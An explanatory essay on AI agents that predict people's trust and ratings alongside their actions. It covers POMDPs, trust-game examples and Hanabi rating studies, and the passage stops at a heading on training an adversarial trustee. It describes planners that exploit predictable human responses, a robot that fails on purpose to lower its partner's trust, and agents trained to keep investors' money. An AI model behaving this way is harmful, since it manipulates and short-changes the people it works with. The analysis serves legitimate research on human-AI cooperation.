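# Predicting what people think of an AI agent as well as what they do, and whether this improves planning with them

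## What it means to predict an attitude as well as an action

An AI agent that works with people has to predict their actions. A robot in a corridor must predict which way a pedestrian will step, and a negotiating assistant must predict whether the other side will accept an offer. An agent can also predict a person's attitude toward it, such as whether they trust it, how they would rate its service, and whether they would choose to work with it again.

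Predicting what people think of an agent overlaps with predicting what they do, because people who think badly of a machine often stop using it. It is therefore not obvious that predicting attitudes adds anything to predicting actions. Part of the question is whether it makes joint work go better. The other part is whether it protects the person, since an agent that predicts only behaviour may treat a person's patience as a resource to use up.

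### Planning with predicted actions

An action model predicts what a person will do next from the history of the interaction. The planner is the part of an agent that chooses actions by predicting their consequences, including the person's responses. For each candidate action, it uses the action model to predict the person's likely response, then scores the outcome with the objective, which is the quantity it maximises. (When an agent learns its behaviour in training, the objective is whatever the training procedure maximises.) The agent carries out the action with the best score, observes what the person does, and plans again.

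Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, sets this out for a robot and a human who each have a reward function, a numerical score for outcomes. In simplified notation, with x for the situation, u for the robot's move and a(u) for the predicted human response to it, the robot chooses

u* = argmax R(x, u, a(u)),

the move with the highest reward R for the robot once the person has responded. In the driving version, the car sometimes merges in front of a human driver because the model predicts that the driver will slow down. Dragan reports a study in a driving simulator in which the robot earned significantly more reward this way than when it treated people as moving obstacles.

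The other driver also has a reward function, but the planner uses it only to predict what they will do and gives no weight to the inconvenience of braking. Slowing for a merging car is a small inconvenience that human drivers impose on each other all day. But a planner of this kind will use anything predictable that raises its score, including a habit of yielding or a reluctance to complain. Exploitation means using predictable features of a person's behaviour to gain at their expense. Game theorists call the plan that scores highest against a given prediction a best response, and a best response is exploitative whenever exploiting the person scores highest.

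A robot can also use the same mathematics to benefit the person. Dragan describes a robot that hands someone a mug. People take it in whatever way is comfortable at that moment, and may then have to twist their arm to put it down. This robot's objective is the person's comfort, so it predicts the short-sighted grasp and holds the mug so that the easy grasp also lets them put it down comfortably. Both robots plan around a predictable human response, but they maximise different things.

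### Attitude, trust and rating

An attitude is a person's evaluation of the agent, such as trust, satisfaction, liking or willingness to work with it again. An attitude model predicts this evaluation from the history of the interaction. A rating is the person's report of their attitude, given on a scale, with a button, in a vote or by choosing between agents.

Researchers use the word "trust" for several things. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) separates trustworthiness (whether the system deserves trust, or seems to), trust itself, and trusting behaviour such as delegating a task or following advice. It cites a common definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Researchers measure this attitude with questionnaires.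 To measure the behaviour, they may use the trust game, in which one player gives money to another, who decides how much to return.

People can report more trust in an AI system than their actions suggest, or less, so predicting their attitudes is not always enough to predict their actions, or the reverse. Everett and colleagues review research in which people report trusting an AI system but then do not use it, perhaps because the risk seems high. They also cite a cross-cultural preprint whose participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet revised their judgements to a similar degree after advice from either.

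A model that covers both gives a joint prediction, P(a, s | h): the probability that the person's next action is a and their attitude is s, given the history h. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, define their prediction task in this form, with the dialogue so far as the history and satisfaction as the attitude. By the rules of probability the joint prediction splits into two factors,

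P(a, s | h) = P(s | h) × P(a | s, h),

first the attitude and then the action given the attitude. Two separate models, one for a and one for s, would lose the connection between them. They could forecast that a tenth of users will quit and that a fifth are dissatisfied without representing that the quitters come from the dissatisfied fifth. For planning, the agent's candidate move has to appear among the conditions as well, which makes the quantity P(a, s | h, u).

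### Three uses of a predicted attitude

Some designers use attitudes to help explain and predict behaviour. They treat the attitude as a hidden state, which affects behaviour but which the agent must infer because it cannot observe it directly. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), a table-clearing robot estimates its partner's trust to predict whether the partner will intervene. The robot maximises task reward, with no separate reward for trust, and in simulation it sometimes fails on purpose to lower its partner's trust.

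A simulated person, meaning a model trained or written to stand in for a human during training or testing, can also output an attitude along with an action. Sun and colleagues want simulated customers that return a satisfaction score with their next action, so that developers can evaluate a dialogue system without recruiting people for every test. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) contains a related prompt for a language model that judges how much a user would trust an agent. The model receives a persona, a scenario and the log up to the current turn, including a simulated user's replies, and must ignore anything that might happen later. Its output is an estimated attitude rather than a rating, because nobody has reported one.

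Finally, the predicted attitude can be part of the objective, so that the agent is rewarded when people trust it or score it highly. This changes the agent's goal, whereas treating the attitude as a hidden state changes only its forecasts. A design can include either feature or both. For example, an agent might infer trust from behaviour and also maximise it.

### Planning with a hidden state

The usual formal tool for hidden states is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, explain it with a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike. The robot cannot tell which corridor it is in, so it keeps a probability for each one and revises these probabilities as it moves and looks around.

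A POMDP lists the possible states of the world, the actions open to the agent, the probability that an action turns one state into another, the reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each observation once an action has led to a given state. The agent's set of probabilities over states is its belief, b. After an action u and an observation o, the new belief in a state s′ is

b′(s′) = P(o | s′, u) × Σ P(s′ | s, u) b(s) ÷ P(o | u, b),

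where the sum runs over all previous states s. The sum carries the old belief forward through whatever the action may have changed. The factor in front of it gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one.

When trust is the hidden state, the agent observes what the person does. Suppose that people who trust the agent accept its help with probability 0.9, and people who do not trust it accept with probability 0.3. The agent initially assigns probability 0.5 to the person trusting it, and offering help does not change that trust. If the person accepts, the probability that they trust the agent rises to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. If they refuse, it falls to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.35) = 0.125.

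Kaelbling and colleagues stress that a POMDP does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information. An offer of help gets some work done and reveals something about the person, and the planner counts both effects in the same sum.

### Two rounds of investment

A small example, modelled on the trust game, shows how much an action model can do alone. A person invests 10, and the agent receives triple that amount, 30. The agent either returns 15 and keeps 15, or returns 5 and keeps 25. The person invests again with probability 0.9 after the fair return and 0.3 after the low one. The agent's objective is to keep as much money as possible over two rounds.

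Kaelbling and colleagues observe that an agent with this kind of objective should maximise its final reward on its last step. The agent will therefore keep 25 in the second round if the person invests at all. If it is fair in the first round, it earns 15 + 0.9 × 25 = 37.5 on average over the two rounds. If it is greedy, it earns 25 + 0.3 × 25 = 32.5. A planner that looks only one round ahead chooses 25 over 15 in the first round and ends up 5 worse off on average.

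| The agent's plan | Agent's expected total | Person's expected net result |
|---|---|---|
| Return 15, then 5 | 37.5 | +0.5 |
| Return 5, then 5 | 32.5 | −6.5 |
| Return 15, then 15 | 28.5 | +9.5 |

Looking ahead is enough to make the agent play fair in the first round. A fair start earns it more than a greedy one whenever the probability of reinvestment is more than 0.4 higher after a fair start, and here it is 0.6 higher. A greedy start also reduces the total to be shared, because each investment creates 20 of new money and the expected number of investments drops from 1.9 to 1.3. This is a small example of the collapse of cooperation, in which people stop contributing, relying on the agent or taking part, so that joint gains are lost.

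### When an attitude model is redundant

The calculation includes no attitude. One could add trust, setting it high after a fair return and low after a low return, and have people reinvest with probability 0.9 when trust is high and 0.3 when it is low. The predictions and the plan would be the same.

An action model that takes in the whole history of actions and observations can, in principle, predict every response that a belief about trust could predict, because the agent computes that belief from the same history and its starting assumptions. Kaelbling and colleagues describe the belief in a POMDP as a sufficient statistic for the past, which means that once the agent has computed it properly, more data about earlier actions and observations would not improve its estimate of the current state. Chen and colleagues include this equivalence in their equations, where the human's choice depends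 on trust exactly as it would depend on the full history. They call trust "a compact approximation of the interaction history", and a trust variable of this sort summarizes the history without adding information to it.

Compression is very useful when data are scarce. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways for a robot car to predict a driver in simulation. One was a neural network that forecast the driver's moves from the recent histories of both cars. The other assumed that the driver maximises a reward function and learned only its weights. The best manoeuvre was to merge in front of the driver, who would make room. A network trained on prerecorded driving did not learn this, because the robot in those recordings only drove at a constant speed. Letting the robot gather data from its own driving did not help either, because it never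 attempted the merge and so never saw the driver yield. The network caught up only after the researchers supplied data from ideal merges, and it needed about ten times as much data as the reward-based model.

The drivers in that experiment were programs, and the model of them was built on a theory of what drivers want, which didn't include any attitude towards the robot. The lesson that still applies is that it is hard to make an action model good enough. For example, an agent that has never short-changed anyone has no data on how people react to being short-changed.

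### What a rating can add

The redundancy argument applies to attitudes that the agent infers from behaviour, but a rating is a new observation and can distinguish people who have behaved identically so far. Sun and colleagues found that after a dialogue system failed to understand customers in a Chinese e-commerce corpus, about 64.3% continued and gave more information, 17.1% switched to a human agent and 9.7% quit. Some of those who continued may have been close to leaving, and their next message might not have shown it.

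An extension of the investment game shows how much predicting attitudes can improve a plan. Suppose there are three rounds, and the agent has already made a low return in the first. Everybody invests again in the second round, but half of the people are annoyed and will invest in the third only if the second return is fair. The other half will invest regardless. Both groups have the same history of actions, so an action model can predict only that each person has a 50% chance of investing again after a low second return. Under that prediction, a fair second return earns 15 + 25 = 40 over the two remaining rounds and a low one earns 25 + 0.5 × 25 = 37.5, so the planner makes a fair return to everyone. A rating after the first round would reveal who is annoyed. The planner could then make a fair second return to the annoyed people, earning 40 from each, and low returns in both rounds to the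 others, earning 50 from each, for an average of 45.

The rating is therefore worth 5 to the agent, at the expense of the tolerant people, who now lose 10 over those two rounds instead of breaking even. Better knowledge of attitudes has made the agent more exploitative because its objective is still its own money.

### The last round

Neither foresight nor a trust variable helps the person in the final round, because there is no later round in which they could refuse to invest. In the two-round game, every plan that maximises the agent's money has it keep 25 in the final round, and the person who trusted it enough to invest again loses 5.

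In an open-ended relationship, by contrast, a self-interested agent can have reason to treat the person fairly. Kaelbling and colleagues note that discounting future rewards by a factor γ is equivalent to an interaction that continues after each step with probability γ. If a refusal to invest ends the relationship for good, permanent fairness is worth 15 ÷ (1 − 0.9γ) to the agent and permanent greed is worth 25 ÷ (1 − 0.3γ). Fairness is worth more when γ, read as the chance that the interaction continues, is above 5/9, or about 0.56.

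When the agent knows which return is its last, only its objective can protect the person from a low one. For example, the person might give a rating of +1 after a fair return and −1 after a low one, and the planner might add the predicted rating, multiplied by a weight w, to the agent's money. The agent then chooses between 15 + w for a fair return and 25 − w for a low one, so it makes the fair return when w exceeds 5. This requires an attitude model rather than an action model, because no later action would reveal how the person felt about the last return. The prediction also has to count in the objective, since with w at zero even a perfect forecast of the −1 would not change the agent's choice.

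The agent could also count the person's money directly and leave attitudes out. The person gains 5 or loses 5, so an agent that valued their money more than its own would be fair in the last round. Ratings are most useful when there is no direct record of how the person has fared. But as Everett and colleagues emphasise, a system can seem trustworthy without being so, and a satisfied rating is then no evidence of good treatment.

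### What a with-and-without test must hold constant

An attitude model that predicts accurately may not improve planning. Jiang and Wang (2026), in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, audited 113 works related to how agents model others. In nine, the main evaluation measured a real person's response to an action that the system or the experimenter had selected, and only two of those nine also scored an explicit forecast of the response. One, a robot study by Soh and colleagues, forecast participants' reported trust on other tasks, which is an attitude. In the other, a study of tutoring in an educational game, predictions on held-out data became more accurate, but the policy chosen with them earned less reward.

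The direct way to test whether predicting attitudes improves planning with people is to compare, with new human participants, two agents that differ only in whether they use those predictions. This comparison is easy to get wrong because designers who add an attitude model often change something else as well.

A predictor with the extra input and one without it should be trained on the same data. Jiang and Wang require this, and the same type of model, for a proposed negotiation experiment. Asking people to rate a partner may change how they treat that partner, so both groups of participants should answer the same questions. Recordings show what followed the moves that people happened to choose, P(a | h, u), but a planner needs to predict what would follow if it imposed the move, which statisticians write P(a | h, do(u)). Suppose that the fair returns in some set of recordings went mostly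 to partners who were already friendly. Part of the 0.9 would then be due to their friendliness, and if the true gap were below 0.4, the greedy start would earn more.

Both agents also need the same planning horizon, the number of steps they look ahead. In the two-round game, a planner with a trust variable and two rounds of foresight beats a one-round planner without the variable by 5, but none of that gain comes from the trust variable. In tests with people, Chen and colleagues compared their robot with one that ignored trust and also pursued short-term performance, so the result cannot be attributed to the trust variable alone. With a short horizon, a wrong prediction can even improve the outcome. Swamy and colleagues found that their structured model wrongly predicted that an aggressive driver would slow down. The short-sighted planner merged in front because of this error, and it scored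 higher over the whole drive than it did with the neural network's predictions.

The objective is the easiest of these to overlook. If one agent maximises money and the other maximises money plus predicted ratings, the second may treat people more kindly entirely because of its different goal. To isolate the value of the prediction, both agents should maximise the same thing, and only one should have the attitude model. Testing the effect of the goal takes a separate comparison, in which both agents have the same attitude model but one gives the predicted ratings zero weight.

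## Collecting people's ratings of a partner and predicting them: the Hanabi study

Comparing planning with and without an attitude model requires ratings to train that model on. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory collected ratings from people who played the card game Hanabi with various AI partners, then looked for measurable properties of the partners that predicted the ratings. They did not use the predictions for planning. But Hanabi is a very restricted setting, so their results give some idea of how predictable people's opinions of a partner are even when there is little else to influence them.

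### How Hanabi works

In Hanabi, two to five players build five piles of cards, one per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each player sees the other players' cards but never their own. On their turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of eight hint tokens to tell a partner which of their cards have a certain colour or number. Discarding earns back a token. A card played out of order costs the team one of its three lives. The final score is the sum of the top cards on the piles, at most 25. Players may not talk, so they must infer what a partner means from their moves. A hint about a newly drawn card, for example, often means that the card should be played at once.

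This makes the game hard for AI agents that have only practised with copies of themselves. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reports that teams of separately trained agents scored only slightly above zero.

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu et al., 2021) compared a partner that followed hand-written rules with one trained by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error to earn a reward. The team scores did not differ statistically, but people generally viewed the learned partner negatively. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, players found the learned partner unpredictable and untrustworthy even when the team scored well.

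### How the 2025 study collected ratings

In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with 241 participants and eight AI partners. The partners ranged from RandomBot, which picks legal moves at random, through bots with hand-written rules to agents trained by reinforcement learning. Each participant played four games with one partner and four with another, without knowing which agents they were. The analysis left out the first game with each partner. Participants received a five-dollar gift card plus a dollar for each point of their average score, which gave them an incentive to score well.

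After each block of four games, participants rated eight statements on seven-point scales. The researchers added six of these ratings into a teamwork score, which they reported as ranging from 0 to 35. The six statements cover teamwork, the person's understanding of the bot's intentions, the bot's understanding of theirs, trust in the bot to do the right thing, the bot's predictability, and whether the team would perform well in a future game. The score therefore mixes several attitudes with a prediction of performance. After both blocks, participants answered seven more questions comparing the two partners.

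The screen also had a button labelled "Partner's Last Move was Questionable". The researchers asked people to click it whenever a move seemed questionable, and told them that clicking it would not change the partner's behaviour. They gave no examples of such moves, to avoid biasing people's judgement.

### What predicted the teamwork rating

Before the games with people, the researchers had the agents play 125 games in each pairing and measured how they played. They then correlated these measurements, and the scores from the games with people, with the teamwork ratings. A correlation r runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in the ratings that the fitted line or curve accounts for. Because RandomBot was so unlike the other agents, the researchers calculated each correlation with and without it.

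| Measure | r with RandomBot | r without RandomBot |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the human and AI together | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Agent's score with a copy of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Agent's score with unrelated AI agents | 0.37 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Variety of the agent's moves | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| Instantaneous coordination (curved fit) | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| How often it discards a card it knows is playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |
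| How often it plays a card it knows is playable | 0.42 | 0.17 |

The score a person achieved with a partner accounts for about 12% of the variation in ratings, or 4% without RandomBot. Two learned agents had the best average scores with unrelated AI partners, about 16 out of 25, but people gave them low teamwork ratings. Siu and colleagues highlight that an agent's score with other AI agents predicts its rating better than its score with people does. For an agent's score with a copy of itself, this is true only if RandomBot is included. Without RandomBot, that score has a correlation of 0.17 with the rating, compared with 0.20 for the score with people.

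The score is a better guide to which partner people prefer when one partner is much more effective than the others. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), 66 people played with three AI partners and then ranked them. One partner's teams averaged 476 points, against 370 and 356 for the other two, and 48 of the 66 people ranked it first. First choices between the two weaker partners did not follow the score, as eight people chose the 370-point partner and ten chose the 356-point one.

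### Instantaneous coordination

Instantaneous coordination, the strongest predictor in the table, is the mutual information between one player's action and the other player's next action. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. With a for the first action and b for the response, it is

I(a; b) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) ÷ (p(a) p(b))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of actions. Suppose that a person hints half the time and discards half the time. If the bot always plays a card after a hint and always gives a hint after a discard, the person's move settles the bot's next move, and the mutual information is one bit. If the bot chooses between playing and hinting by tossing a coin, it is zero.

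Siu and colleagues expected agents with a middle level of responsiveness to the last move to get the best ratings, because an agent that reacts too closely to that move may neglect plans that take several turns. They therefore fitted an upside-down parabola instead of a straight line. RandomBot, at 0.02, and the two agents at the other extreme, at 0.44 and 0.45, were about equally far from the preferred level. Three related agents that received some of the highest ratings had values from 0.16 to 0.33. They were trained with off-belief learning, which discourages private conventions between partners.

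The comparison with the score is not quite fair, because a parabola can fit data more flexibly than a straight line. Each agent also has only one value for instantaneous coordination, so the curve is fitted to eight distinct values, or seven without RandomBot, however many people gave ratings. The curve therefore predicts the same rating from everyone who plays with a given agent. An attitude model in the sense used here would also take account of what happened in each person's own games.

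### Discarding a playable card

If a player knows that a card is playable, discarding it is what game theorists call a dominated move, because playing it scores a point immediately and is better whatever the partner does next. Siu and colleagues calculate that, among the agents other than RandomBot, discarding a playable card on one more turn in every hundred goes with a teamwork rating 9 points lower, about a quarter of the scale. Playing a playable card one percentage point more often goes with a rating only 0.6 points higher. The difference may be partly because people react more strongly to bad events than to good ones.

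The paper describes the 9-point drop as an effect of the discards, but the data cannot establish this. None of the non-random agents discarded playable cards on more than about 0.5% of turns, so an increase of a full percentage point lies outside the range that people experienced. Within that range, the same slope gives a difference of at most 4.5 points. The two agents that made these discards most often were also the two with hand-written rules, and they differed from the learned agents in many other ways. Isolating the effect would require changing only how often a single agent discards playable cards and collecting new ratings.

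The button clicks are separate evidence that people dislike dominated moves. Of the clicks after the AI played a card, 43% followed a card it knew was unplayable. Of the clicks after it discarded, 13% followed a card it knew was playable. The other 87% were complaints about discards that this definition of a bad move does not cover.

### Using the correlations as a training reward

Siu and colleagues hope their measures can replace people's ratings during training, because reinforcement learning takes far more games than people could rate. They suggest a reward that combines the score with the other measures, and say the correlations could help set the weights. They did not train an agent this way, so they did not test whether people would like one.

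Correlations of this size predict individual ratings poorly. If the measure and the ratings were both normally distributed, the measure would put two randomly chosen ratings in the right order about 61% of the time with a correlation of 0.33 and about 67% of the time with a correlation of 0.52, compared with 50% for random guessing.

However, the average rating may matter more for training than the individual one. Suppose that people rate one agent 2 points higher than another on average, while ratings of the same agent have a standard deviation of 7 points. The correlation between agent and rating is only 0.14, but the first agent is still the better choice on average. A weak correlation can therefore help a developer choose between existing agents, if there are enough agents to show that the pattern is real.

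Using a measure to train an agent is riskier than using it to choose between existing agents, because training searches for behaviour that scores as high as possible on the measure. Variety of moves correlates at 0.30 with the rating among the non-random agents, but RandomBot had the most varied moves and the lowest ratings. An agent rewarded only for variety would learn to play more like RandomBot. A penalty for discarding playable cards would be safer, though good agents would gain little from it because they almost never discard them. A reward for instantaneous coordination would have to peak at the right level, which Siu and colleagues expect to change with the setting and the strategy.

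### Warmth, competence and the choice of partner

The two players in Hanabi have the same goal. *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) used Coins, a game in which the players' goals may differ. Two players of different colours move around a small room and collect coins of either colour. A player earns one point for any coin, but when a player takes a coin of the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. Both do best if they collect only coins of their own colour.

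The researchers trained selfish agents, which valued only their own reward, and prosocial ones, which also valued the other player's. They then made one agent of each kind clumsy by replacing half of its moves with random ones. Participants rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent each agent seemed on five-point scales. The first two ratings form a warmth score and the other two a competence score.

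In two studies with about 100 people each, participants also said which of two agents they preferred. In a third study, 301 people each played one episode with one agent and rated the agent. They learned only afterwards that there would be another episode, which they could play with the same agent or alone, and the researchers carried out their choice. The table shows how well three models accounted for these preferences, as R², the approximate share of variation explained. Only figures in the same column are comparable, because the second study changed the payoffs so that nobody could lose points, and the third uses a different type of R².

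| What the model used | Study 1: stated preference | Study 2: stated preference | Study 3: actual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's score | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Which agents they played with | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Perceived warmth and competence | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

Impressions predicted preferences better than the score did in every study, and adding them to the score improved the predictions. In the third study, each additional unit of warmth multiplied the odds of playing with the agent again by 2.1, which would raise an even chance to about 68%. Perceived competence made no significant difference to that choice, and in the first two studies people somewhat preferred agents they considered less competent. McKee and colleagues did not expect this. Perhaps a clumsy selfish agent takes fewer of a player's coins than a skilful one, and people did prefer the clumsy selfish agent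 to the steady one.

These results support the earlier argument that a rating can distinguish people who look the same in other data. Two people who played with the same agent could form different impressions of it, and the difference helped predict what they did next. But the comparison does not include an action model with the full record of the game. That record would include how many of the person's coins the agent took and when, so a model using it might achieve much of the same improvement in prediction without the warmth rating.

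### Predicting trust from logged behaviour

In *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours*, Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues (2021) tried to predict people's trust ratings from what they did in a game. Thirty participants defended cities from falling missiles with the help of five agents, one at a time. The agent moved the crosshair, and the person fired and could take over the aiming at any moment. After each of three 90-second rounds with an agent, the person rated the statement "I can trust the agent" from 1 to 11. Each person gave 15 ratings, for a total of 450.

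The time people spent aiming for themselves correlated with their trust at −0.80. Performance measures, such as the share of missiles destroyed, correlated with trust at 0.50 to 0.61. A regression of trust on aiming time, performance, difficulty, reported workload, age and gender had an adjusted R² of 0.915, or 0.893 without workload, age and gender.

These R² values are probably too high. The same analysis lists an R² of 0.686 for age alone, although the correlation between age and trust was only 0.08. An ordinary regression could not produce both numbers, but one fitted without an intercept could, because its R² compares the model's errors with those from always predicting zero instead of the average rating. If the analysis left out the intercept, the published averages and standard errors imply that 0.915 corresponds to an ordinary R² of roughly 0.7.

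That would still be a good fit, but the task made a good fit fairly easy to get. The flawless agent had an average trust rating of 10.6 and the two unreliable agents about 2.2, and people had to take over from the unreliable ones far more often. It would be harder, and more useful to a planner, to predict how trust differs between people who use the same agent, or how people would rate an agent that the model was not fitted to. A good fit to ratings already collected doesn't show that the model can make either prediction.

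Trust depended on more than how well an agent aimed. Daronnat and colleagues calibrated two of the agents to perform equally well alone, but one always missed in the same direction while the other missed at random. People rated their trust in the consistent agent at 7.8 on average and in the erratic one at 6.3. They also took over less often and destroyed more missiles with the consistent agent, presumably because they could learn to allow for its errors.

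### Questionnaires made for cooperation

A single question about trust may miss much of what people think of a partner. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) developed two questionnaires and tested them with 409 people across three studies. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 statements about a partner's behaviour in one interaction, such as whether it made its goals clear. The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements about the team as a whole, the partner's contribution and the person's own contribution.

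In one study, 94 students played two games of Hanabi with each of three partners and rated how cooperative each partner seemed on a scale from 1 to 6. The average rating was 4.1 for another human, 3.7 for a rule-based agent and 2.4 for an agent trained by reinforcement learning. Students were told whether a partner was human before rating it, which may partly explain the small gap between the human and the rule-based agent.

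Across all the samples, people's answers to the different cooperativity statements correlated closely, with an average Cronbach's alpha of 0.93 out of a maximum of 1, so the statements measure something consistently. This consistency doesn't show that they predict what people will do or how well the team will perform, and Attig and colleagues leave the link to task performance and errors for later research. They also warn that their scales may correlate with other questionnaires partly because people filled in everything in the same session.

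People rated their own contribution about the same whichever partner they had, averaging 4.5 with the human, 4.7 with the rule-based agent and 4.6 with the learned agent. Their ratings of the partner's contribution fell from 4.4 to 3.9 to 2.4 across the same three partners. An agent that relied on people's ratings of their own contribution would therefore not detect that they had a bad partner.

### Few ratings for many actions

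An action model gets a new example at every move, but an attitude model gets one only when someone answers a question. In the first study by McKee and colleagues, each participant played 12 episodes of 300 steps and could move or stand still at each of the 3,600 steps. Each participant also gave 48 trait ratings and stated six preferences, about one answer for every 67 steps. The four traits combine into two scores, so the 48 ratings amount to 24 measurements of attitude, and they describe only four agents.

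| Study | People | What each person played | What each person reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siu and colleagues | 241 | 8 Hanabi games | 2 teamwork ratings, 7 comparisons, optional clicks |
| McKee and colleagues, study 1 | 101 | 12 episodes of Coins | 48 trait ratings, 6 preferences |
| McKee and colleagues, study 3 | 301 | 1 episode before choosing | 4 trait ratings, 1 choice |
| Daronnat and colleagues | 30 | 15 rounds with an agent | 15 trust ratings |
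| Attig and colleagues, Hanabi study | 94 | 6 Hanabi games | Both questionnaires, 3 times |

With so few ratings, an attitude model has to be much simpler than an action model or share parts with it. A developer could, for example, train a network to predict actions, then use the ratings only to learn how the network's summary of the history relates to attitude. But a summary that predicts the next move well may leave out what annoyed the person.

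### When and how to ask

People gave most of these ratings after a game or round, when they knew how it had gone. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), trust in an AI teammate averaged 3.36 among participants who had won and 2.44 among those who had lost or drawn. There were only 21 games, and better teammates may also win more, but ratings given at the end may partly reflect the result. Planning during a game requires information about what the person thinks at that point. A rating given after four games also doesn't show which move raised or lowered it.

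A button solves the timing problem, but its data are harder to interpret. Someone who does not click may be content, busy or unaware of the button. Also, 43% of clicks followed the play of a card known to be unplayable, but a planner needs the share of such plays that people click on. Calculating that share also requires counting the plays that drew no click.

Asking people for ratings more often would provide more data but disturb the task. Daronnat and colleagues note that stopping people to ask about trust is often too disruptive. Answering may also affect what people do next. In the third study by McKee and colleagues, everybody rated the agent's warmth just before choosing whether to keep it, and some may have chosen in line with the rating they had just given. A control group that chose without rating the agent would have revealed any such effect. Once an agent acts on the ratings it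 receives, people can also use them to bargain, so ratings given when they have no effect on the agent may be a poor guide to ratings given when they do.

People also use scales differently. Suppose one person gives two partners 30 and 25 out of 35, and another gives the same partners 15 and 10. Both prefer the first partner by 5 points, but a model that predicts raw ratings would treat their answers as a large disagreement. Random assignment evens out these differences in an agent's average rating, but they remain in the individual ratings and lower the correlations. If each person has met at least two partners, researchers can remove much of the difference by comparing each rating with the person's own average or by asking for direct comparisons. Other instruments have the same problem, such as Muir's trust questionnaire and satisfaction labels from outside annotators. Votes avoid the scale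 but record only which option someone preferred.

A choice with consequences is less likely than a stated preference to be mere politeness. McKee and colleagues found that warmth predicted both, so in their game what people said was a reasonable guide to what they would do. Stated preferences are also easier to collect. However, no participant both stated a preference and made the choice. An agent whose users can leave would need some data of both kinds from the same people to learn how far it can rely on stated preferences.

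### Applying ratings to a new agent

The correlations in the 2025 Hanabi study depend heavily on which agents people rated. Playing a card that one knows is unplayable loses a life, so doing it more often should lower an agent's rating. Across all eight agents, however, the frequency of this mistake had a positive correlation of 0.33 with the rating. The correlation was close to zero without RandomBot, and negative when HolmesBot, one of the bots with hand-written rules, was also removed. This is probably because these two bots lost so quickly that they seldom had the chance to make the mistake. A model trained on all eight agents would have predicted higher ratings for agents that made it more often.

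A direct check is to fit the model to ratings of all but one agent, predict how people will rate the one left out, and repeat this for each agent. Siu and colleagues report correlations across the agents they tested, not predictions of this kind. Eight agents would allow only eight such checks, so adding agents would help more than having more people rate the same ones. Some of the new agents should differ only in a single habit, assigned at random, so that the model can separate the effect of that habit from the effects of the agent's other traits.

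Some people's ratings will also be missing. *The Hanabi Challenge* notes that online players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, which biases the records. In an experiment that asks for ratings at the end, people who leave early give none, and they may well be the most dissatisfied. Recording who left and when would at least make it possible to model the remaining ratings without assuming they represent everyone.

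A model that passes these tests can still become outdated once an agent plans with it. The agent will choose moves that the model predicts people will like, including moves that none of the rated agents made. The model's errors will be largest for those moves, because it has no ratings of them. As with the simulated robot car that never tried to merge, the remedy is to collect the missing data, here by having people rate the new agent and retraining the model on their answers.

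## Planning with a model of choices alone: two trust games

The Hanabi researchers collected ratings but did not use them for planning. Two other groups planned using only a model of what people would choose. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained an agent to keep as much as it could of the money people invested with it. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, trained an agent that greatly increased what people earned from a shared pool.

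The two groups used much the same procedure. They recorded people's choices in a game and trained a neural network to imitate those choices. They then used reinforcement learning to train an agent against this simulated person, and tested the agent on new people. Most of the planning therefore happens during training, when the agent learns a policy (a rule that gives its action in each situation) before it meets a real person.

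### A network that imitates investors

Dezfouli and colleagues used a ten-round trust game. In each round, a person playing the investor receives 20 units and sends any part of them, x, to a trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee repays some of it, y. The investor finishes the round with 20 − x + y and the trustee with 3x − y. Investors earned one US cent per unit plus a fixed 40 cents.

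The agent played the trustee and could repay 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled amount. The investor profits only if the trustee repays more than a third of it, so the investor loses money under the two lowest options.

To get training data, the researchers had 232 people play with random repayments. People generally invested more after the trustee repaid a larger share. Because the repayments were random, the data show how people respond to a repayment that the agent imposes.

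The researchers then trained a recurrent neural network on these games. A network of this type reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a set of numbers, its internal state, from each step to the next. After every round, it updates the state with the latest investment and repayment, then gives a probability for each of five ranges of investment, from 0–4 units up to 17–20. Training minimises

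L = −Σ log π(a),

where π(a) is the probability that the network gave to the choice a person actually made, and the sum runs over all people and rounds. The loss is low when the network gives high probabilities to what people did.

According to Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan's *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, the network for the trust game had only three recurrent units, so it summarizes a person's history in three numbers. One of them may well behave like trust, rising after a generous repayment and falling after a stingy one. But the network is an action model, because the researchers trained it only to predict investments and used no reports of trust.

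### Training the adversary

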